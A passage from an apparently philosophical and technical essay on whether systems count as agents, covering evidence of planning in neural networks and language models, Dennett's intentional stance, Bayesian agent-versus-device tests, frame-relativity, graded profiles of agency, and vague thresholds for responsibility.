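This is stronger evidence than anyone has from rats, because the researchers changed the plan and the behaviour followed. They specified only the beginning of the long route, so the network had to fill in most of it. But they marked the short route as "never" at every step, which closed it off.

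The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. It consists mainly of examples in which the network replaced a poor route with a better one. The experiment with two routes changed the routes themselves, not the outcomes the network predicted for them. However, the network also revised its plans when walls appeared or disappeared in a puzzle, which had not happened in training. This is close to a devaluation test, because a new wall changes what a route leads to.

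Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in any environment. Sokoban is unusually convenient because its plans can be laid out on the same grid as the puzzle.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey reported that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it, even though it writes only one word or piece of a word at a time. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found activity that stood for "rabbit" and "habit". The second line normally ended in "rabbit", but when they suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

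*What's the plan?* (2026) divides this ability into forward planning, in which the rhyme is already present in the model's activity at the end of the first line, and backward planning, in which the rhyme then influences the words that lead up to it. The paper tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and found signs of planning much like those in Haiku.

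Attempts to repeat the result in other models have had mixed success, and size seems to matter. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), altering the activity for a rhyme at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes could read more about the coming rhyme at the line break than from later words, but within two families of models, the difference was clear only in the largest member. In the small models tested in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), no change at the line break redirected the rhyme across 8,640 lines, although the same changes worked just before the model wrote the rhyming word. Small models therefore seem to choose the rhyme when they get to it. The model in Anthropic's experiment was hundreds of times larger, and the paper suggests that planning begins at some size in between.

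Evidence from probes needs particular care because a model at the line break has just read the first line's last word, so its activity may represent the sound to match without representing a choice of word. It is better evidence of planning if changing the activity changes the rhyme.

Backward planning is harder to establish. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, researchers steered a model towards a new rhyme as it wrote each line, then kept the middle of the line and let the model finish it without steering. The model returned to its original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with almost 100% when it continued from the original middle. The new middle had evidently made the original rhyme less natural. But when the steering continued, the model reached the new rhyme equally often from either middle, so the new middle did not make that rhyme any easier to reach.

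Even in Haiku, choosing a rhyme early doesn't show that the model compared futures. It had two candidate rhymes, but nobody has shown that it worked out what line each would lead to and chose the rhyme whose line it preferred. The early rhyme resembles an intention in Bratman's sense, a decision already made that limits what comes next. The model might have made that decision by comparing lines, or out of a habit of picking common rhymes.

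Rhyme may also be a special case. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) looked for similar planning sites in computer code and in writing about cooking and found none. Poetry is common enough in training data for models to develop distinct internal features for groups of rhymes, which researchers can find and change. Plans for code or recipes may exist in a form that these tools can't detect, so failing to find them is weak evidence that they are absent.

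### What success at many goals implies

In *General agents contain world models* (first circulated as *General agents need world models*), Jonathan Richens and three colleagues proved that any agent good enough at a wide range of goals must contain a model of its environment, whatever its internal design. A model here means the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

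The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the state fully, the probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent is a fixed rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal may be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance. Anyone who knows the agent's rule can then estimate each probability with an error of at most

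*√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].*

For example, suppose *P* is 0.75 and the agent can handle goals with 101 sub-goals. The error is at most 0.065 if the agent achieves 90% of the best possible success, and at most 0.087 if it achieves only half. So an agent that often fails at long tasks must still know a lot about its surroundings.

The proof uses carefully chosen either-or goals for the agent. For example, an observer might want to find the probability that a robot on an icy floor moves right when it tries to. The observer gives the robot the goal of trying ten times, returning to the start after each attempt, and succeeding either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these two options.

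If the true probability is 0.75, the chance of at most seven successes is 0.47, so an ideal robot will aim for more than seven. The chance of at most eight is 0.76, so when *r* reaches 8 the robot will switch to aiming for at most eight. From the switch alone, the observer can tell that the probability lies between 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 attempts, the robot switches at 75, and the range narrows to between 0.744 and 0.754. An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, so the limit on the error depends on *δ*.

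Richens and colleagues also tried a version of this on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. The models' error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result does not extend to agents that care only about the next step. If the robot has to reach a square immediately, it needs to know only which action is most likely to get it there. Moving right is the best choice if it works 75% of the time and moving left works 25% of the time, but also if the chances are 3% and 2%. A second theorem shows that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind reveal nothing about the size of any single probability. Such an agent may have a model but does not need one, so the first result cannot help identify the simplest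 planners, which look one step ahead.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that act partly at random and, with some limits, to agents that cannot see the whole state. For instance, if every state looks the same to an agent, its best behaviour may not depend on the probabilities, so nobody could recover them from that behaviour. The paper also points out that the goals in the original proof only require the agent to tell which of two events is more likely, not to move around intelligently.

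A system that has a model may not use it to compare futures, and Richens and colleagues say they have not proved that it does. Their theorem concerns only which action follows from which goal and history. It applies equally to a robot that searches for a route and to one that compares nothing and reads each action from a complete look-up table. The table's entries would switch at the same value of *r*, so an observer could recover the same probabilities from them.

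Such a table is impractical outside a small maze, but a system without one need not be searching, since a compact set of rules could contain the same information. To tell rules from a search, an experimenter would have to change a single prediction inside the system, such as where a corridor leads, and see whether every choice that depends on the corridor changes accordingly.

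## Whether there is a fact about where the line falls

Researchers who knew everything about how a system worked, including every prediction it made, could still disagree about whether to call it an agent. Perhaps the answer depends on who is describing the system. Perhaps agency comes in degrees, so it should be measured instead of judged present or absent. A more sceptical view is that "agent" is a convenient label for things that have little in common. Or the boundary may be real but blurred, so that some systems are neither clearly agents nor clearly not.

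### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, you use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, you assume it works as designed, so you can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett argues that a system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and over a wide range, because there is nothing more to having them.

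This seems to count everything as an agent. Dennett's own example is the lectern in his lecture room. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He replies that this description predicts nothing new, since we already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs to fit. By contrast, assuming that a chess player wants to win narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen likely ones.

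A second objection is that we need the intentional stance because of our own limits. Martians with a perfect grasp of physics could predict people particle by particle, so for them people would seem to be no more agents than lecterns are. Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different movements of the fingers and voice, and the market will respond the same way to all of them. The Martians could predict each case without seeing what the cases have in common.

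Dennett wrote that although we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, the facts about its success are "perfectly objective". His view is therefore less observer-relative than it is often taken to be. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), for example, summarises it as roughly the claim that no observer-independent truth settles whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Dennett does accept that two interpretations of a person may predict equally well, and that no further fact then settles which is right. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats this as the normal case, holding that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent.

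Even if the success of the intentional stance is objective, someone still has to decide how much success is enough. The thermostat barely qualifies, because its circuit could control the water level in a tank just as well, so hardly anything about it concerns heat. If it could also recognise shivering people, buy its own fuel and check the windows for draughts, it could do fewer other jobs without changes. Dennett thinks beliefs about heat become more definite as a system gains such connections to its surroundings.

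### Weighing goals against rules

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg turned the choice of stance into a calculation. Their observer compares a "device", which follows a rule linking what it senses to what it does, with an "agent", which mostly does what serves some goal. If both start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

*P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].*

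Here is a simplified example. A robot comes to ten junctions and turns towards a charging socket every time. If it is an agent that wants the socket, it takes the right turn with some probability *p*. The observer doesn't know *p* and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of ten successes is then the average of *p*¹⁰, which is 1/11. If the robot is a device and the junctions all look different, its rule needs a separate entry for each one. The observer cannot guess any of these entries in advance, so the chance of the ten turns is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. The probability that the robot is an agent is

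*(1/11) / (1/11 + 1/1,024) = 0.99.*

Suppose the junctions all look the same and the socket is always on the right. A single entry, "turn right", covers every junction, so the device explanation also gives 1/11, and the probability of agency falls to 0.5. The thermostat is similar, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. For a falling stone, physics gives the better prediction, because the goal of reaching the ground does not explain why the path is a parabola. For the part of the Go program AlphaGo that suggests moves without searching, the goal is the simpler explanation, because the rule is a huge list of numbers and "it wants to win" is four words. So by this test, a system can be an agent without comparing any futures.

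The result depends on the observer's assumptions. Suppose the observer of the robot also considers three other goals, and half of the robot's turns happen to lead towards each of them. The observer then has to divide the probability of the agent explanation among four goals. In the case with identical junctions, this lowers the probability of agency from 0.5 to 0.2.

In the experiments, the verdict also depended on what the observer assumed about agents. One system headed for a coloured balloon and then switched to another. Each explanation's score was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the path, so lower is better. The device explanation scored 64, an agent with a fixed goal scored 92, and an agent that could change goals scored 30. An observer would therefore be almost certain that the system was a device if they did not expect agents to change goals, and almost certain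 that it was an agent if they did. Another system, which turned whenever it met a wall, was classified as a device, but the observer's list of possible goals included only the four balloons, not avoiding walls.

A high probability can also come from comparing two bad explanations. One system moved at random for 100 steps, and neither explanation predicted it well. The scores were 141.64 for a device and 144.11 for an agent. The difference of 2.47 gives odds of *e*²·⁴⁷, about 12 to 1, or a probability of 0.92 that the system was a device.

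### Four choices behind every verdict

Abel and colleagues argue that this dependence on the observer is unavoidable. They adapt four properties of agents from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and argue that for each property, an observer has to make a separate choice before judging whether a system has it. Together these choices make up a frame.

An agent must be an individual, so the observer has to choose its boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. The stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. In a learning program, the boundary could enclose the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the best policy can change with that choice.

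An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that collapses under a wrecking ball gets its energy from elsewhere. An observer who uses a causal model to make such judgements has to choose the variables, and in some cases one choice reveals an agent and another does not.

The agent must have goals, and since any behaviour fits some goal, the observer needs a principle for telling meaningful goals from empty ones. The agent must also adapt. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh pointed out in 1963 that every system adapts to something, so the observer has to decide which changes count as adaptation.

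The thermostat shows how much can turn on these choices.

| Property | Choice that favours agency | Choice that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | the boundary encloses the thermostat and heater | the boundary encloses the whole house and its owner |
| Source of action | the variables are temperature and heating | the variables include the designer's decisions |
| Goals | any state that the system restores is a goal | a goal must matter to the system itself |
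| Adaptation | switching the heater on counts | only a change in the switching rule counts |

Abel and colleagues conclude that the agency of any system is relative to a frame and that the choice of frame is arbitrary. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof, and even an exact definition of a frame, to later work. They say that plausible choices of variables disagree in some cases and that judgements of adaptation vary for many systems, but it does not follow that the choices are open for every system. A frame could count a traveller's legs as part of the railway station, but that would make her movements harder to predict. McCarthy and Hayes had similarly argued that very few systems divide neatly in two different ways.

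There may also be grounds for choosing one frame over another, even if a frame is always needed. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose, but suggest that one might prefer the frame that predicts or explains best. If that principle is sound, the choice is not arbitrary, although the principle may still permit more than one answer about whether a thermostat is an agent.

Rajcic and Søgaard also deny that goal-directedness is objective, arguing that a measurement of it shows only how well a formal model fits the system. They are right about what the measurement shows, but how well a model fits can be an objective fact, just as whether a shoe fits depends on the foot and not on anyone's opinion.

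Timaite and Castelle give the describer a larger role in *Agents without Agency*. They argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to machines in social settings, so researchers should study when people make these attributions. In one study, some participants regarded a chatbot as an agent and others did not. Timaite and Castelle also reject talk of "more" or "less" agency because they think there is no quantity to measure. Their approach can explain why people use the word as they do. But people can agree that something has a goal and then find that this doesn't help them predict anything, so an attribution may be mistaken in a way that studying the people who make it would not reveal.

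### Degrees and profiles

Other researchers keep agency as a property of the system but give up the single line. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to define it as a yes-or-no property. They list four characteristics that tend to increase it:

- how far a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so
- how directly it affects the world
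- how far it acts as if someone designed it for a measurable objective
- how far ahead it plans

A program that writes a literature review when given only a topic is more agentic than a search engine, which leaves the user to choose and read the papers. Yet the same paper describes many factory robots as autonomous but without agency, which is a yes-or-no judgement.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) score systems from 0 to 5 on four scales, including efficacy and generality. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, reached only through people, or physical. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. They scored four systems, some of which are now old.

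| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung compares such profiles by a rule that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. On these scores, the rule ranks Claude above both ChatGPT and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car above AlphaGo. It does not rank the other three pairs. For example, the car is more autonomous than Claude but less general.

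Dung's own dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, by which he means acting for reasons. A system can score high on some and low on others. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, scores high on everything except efficacy. But Dung treats goal-directedness as the basis for the rest. A robot that picks its movements at random may act without help and affect its surroundings, but it is not an agent because it has no goals. Tables and pocket calculators are not agents either, but bacteria are, because they reliably avoid harmful stimuli.

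Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also set a minimum for agency. They say an agent must have a goal and be able to influence its environment, although their efficacy scale includes an "agent" that can only observe.

Measuring agency in degrees does not remove the line if the scale has a real zero. People can have more or fewer children, but having none is still clearly different from having one. If goal-directedness means that ascribing goals helps with prediction, as it does for Dung, its zero is as hard to locate as the limits of the intentional stance. Counting the futures that a system compares gives a clearer zero, but it leaves out the bacterium.

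### Whether "agent" names a natural kind

A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is rather than what people want. Gold is a standard example, since every gold atom has 79 protons. Weeds are not a natural kind, because a weed is a plant growing where someone does not want it.

The case against agency as a natural kind starts from how messy and varied known agents are. People act from a mixture of impulses, emotions and rules of thumb, while a language model can behave like an agent by continuing text as a character would. Calling both agents may summarise what they do without identifying anything they share. Derek Parfit thought that once we know how a person's memories and intentions connect over time, there is no further fact about whether it is the same person. Likewise, once we know how a system predicts, remembers and selects actions, there may be no further fact about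 whether it is an agent.

Researchers who treat agency as a single kind with an ideal form may assume that every agent tends towards that form, usually a perfect maximiser of one score. The standard argument for this assumption is the money pump. Suppose someone has no preference between being a good writer and being a good lawyer, and none between being a good lawyer and being a slightly worse writer. If she accepts every trade she doesn't object to, she can swap good writing for law, and law for worse writing, and end up with a career she likes less than her first. A single ranking of all careers would prevent this, but so would a policy of giving up her present career only for one she definitely prefers, which doesn't require her to rank writing against law.

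If the definition by weighted futures gives each future a number, any two futures are comparable, but some of this person's are not. The definition should therefore allow some pairs of futures to have no ranking. She is still an agent, since she ranks good writing above worse writing and acts accordingly.

The argument is less convincing against agency in general. Not every concept of agency involves maximising a score, so doubts about maximisers do not automatically apply to all of them. The standard for a natural kind may also be too strict. Biologists disagree about where one species ends and another begins, but they do not conclude that species are like weeds, a category that depends on what people want to grow. Disagreement alone is weak evidence that there is no fact to find. People once disagreed about whether heat was a fluid or a kind of motion, though heat was the same thing throughout.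 But whether a bath is *hot* depends partly on the bather. The dispute is about whether "agent" is more like "heat" or "hot".

The word "agent" might also be like "jade", which turned out to cover two different minerals. It may cover both systems that maintain themselves and systems that compare futures. Many animals do both, which would explain why one word seemed enough until people built chess programs, which compare futures but don't maintain themselves. In that case agency would not be one natural kind, but there would still be facts about which systems do each.

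### A blurred boundary

A chair is not perfectly separate from the floor, since a few bonds may form where they touch. But the bonds within the chair are far stronger, and anyone who measured them would find the difference. Similarly, when Ann and Ben talk, far more information flows within Ann's brain than between the two of them.

The gap does not depend on the people who measure it, even though they cannot observe it independently of a model, because measuring bonds already requires a model that divides the world into parts. Any model that correctly predicts what happens when someone lifts the chair has to include the gap in some form.

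The example supports real boundaries *around* agents, but a boundary *between* agents and everything else would need its own gap, such as a large difference between systems that compare predicted outcomes and systems that do not, with few cases in the middle. How many cases lie in the middle is an empirical question, and animals with rudimentary prediction may be among them.

The distinction could still hold even with many such cases. The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, seems to show otherwise. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else. Applying this reasoning 9,999 times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

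A similar series exists for planning. A robot searches for its route through a maze with ten doors, each open or shut, so it might face any of 1,024 situations at the entrance. Engineers replace the search with a stored answer for one situation, then for another, until every answer comes from a table. If adding one stored answer never turns a planner into a non-planner, the robot still plans at the end, although it no longer compares anything. But if we start by assuming that the robot with the full table does not plan, the same reasoning would show that the original robot did not plan either, so the argument cannot establish either conclusion.

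Some philosophers think there is an exact point at which the robot stops planning, but nobody can know where it is. Others think statements about the middle cases are neither true nor false, or are true to a degree. If truth comes in degrees, each stored answer might make "this robot plans" less true by 1/1,024, which is too little to notice, but 1,024 such steps take the statement from wholly true to wholly false. On all of these views, the robot still clearly plans at the start of the series and clearly doesn't at the end.

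In this example, after 500 replacements, the robot searches in 524 situations and looks up the answer in 500. On any given occasion, there is a definite answer to whether it compares routes, but it is vague how often it must do so for the whole robot to count as a planner. Other cases will be less clear, since a brain might form a prediction so faint that it barely affects the choice. It seems reasonable to require, as Dung does, that an account of agency give a definite answer for most things, though it may leave some borderline cases.

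### Two marbles

In *A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism*, Pumo bases moral value on agency and claims that agency is continuous throughout reality, so no part of the world lacks it completely. This seems to conflict with Pumo's example of two marbles that follow the same path. The first rolls where its mass takes it, while the second has an engine and an algorithm that selects the path. Both are deterministic, but Pumo says only the second "chose its path". The essay's editor calls it extremely speculative, but the example is a useful test of whether agency can be everywhere and still have a threshold.

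If choosing just means having some agency, the claims contradict each other, because the ordinary marble has some agency and so must have chosen a little. They are consistent if choosing requires a certain amount or arrangement of agency, just as all water above absolute zero has some thermal energy but only some of it is boiling. Pumo suggests one such arrangement, in which an algorithm controls the movement of the whole, as it does in the second marble. In a random lump of matter, any information processing takes place among the smallest parts, so the lump as a whole is not a coherent individual.

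Both claims can therefore stand, but only the second distinguishes the marbles from each other. Someone could deny that an ordinary marble has any agency and still accept everything Pumo says about the engine. Pumo is also right that a difference of degree need not be trivial, but this does not show that the scale extends down to marbles.

Since both marbles follow the same path, any difference in agency must lie in how they work or in what they would do elsewhere. An algorithm that just stores the instructions "left, then right" no more selects the path than a groove in the table would. The case that an algorithm chose its path is much stronger if it predicts where several paths lead and takes the best one.

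### Different lines for different purposes

Different purposes may call for different thresholds. We can predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win, but nobody would hold it responsible for winning. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports that AI researchers often describe agents without assuming that they have subjectivity or robust moral responsibility.

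Lawyers and economists often use "agent" differently, to mean someone who acts on another's behalf. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that economists may treat a company's directors as agents of its shareholders, but that this is not true agency according to a standard summary of American common law. A program could meet an engineer's definition of an agent without meeting the legal or the economic one.

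Moral status may depend on a different threshold of agency, or on something other than agency. Pumo would let people play against a chess program without worrying about its defeats, because it is a tool with little potential to act independently. Someone who thinks that only suffering matters would ask whether the program feels anything. Dung's five dimensions can't settle that question, because he defines agency without reference to consciousness, and a being could in principle score highest on all five without feeling anything.

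Varying the threshold is harmless as long as people say which one they are using, but calling a system an agent for one purpose then no longer supports conclusions about it for another. Suppose a company calls its delivery robot an agent because it plans its own routes, and the robot injures someone. The company might then suggest that the robot, as an agent, is to blame. Timaite and Castelle warn that developers have an incentive to encourage this shift of blame. Chan and colleagues block it by separating agency from responsibility altogether, and note that an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. So showing that the robot plans would not settle who should pay.

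Having several thresholds for agency also makes evidence harder to share. A devaluation experiment can provide good evidence that a rat predicts outcomes, but a philosopher who needs a threshold for moral concern has to argue separately that this kind of prediction matters morally. That argument would be needed only once if there were a single threshold. Two people who use different thresholds can agree on everything the rat does and everything in its brain, and still disagree about whether it is an agent.
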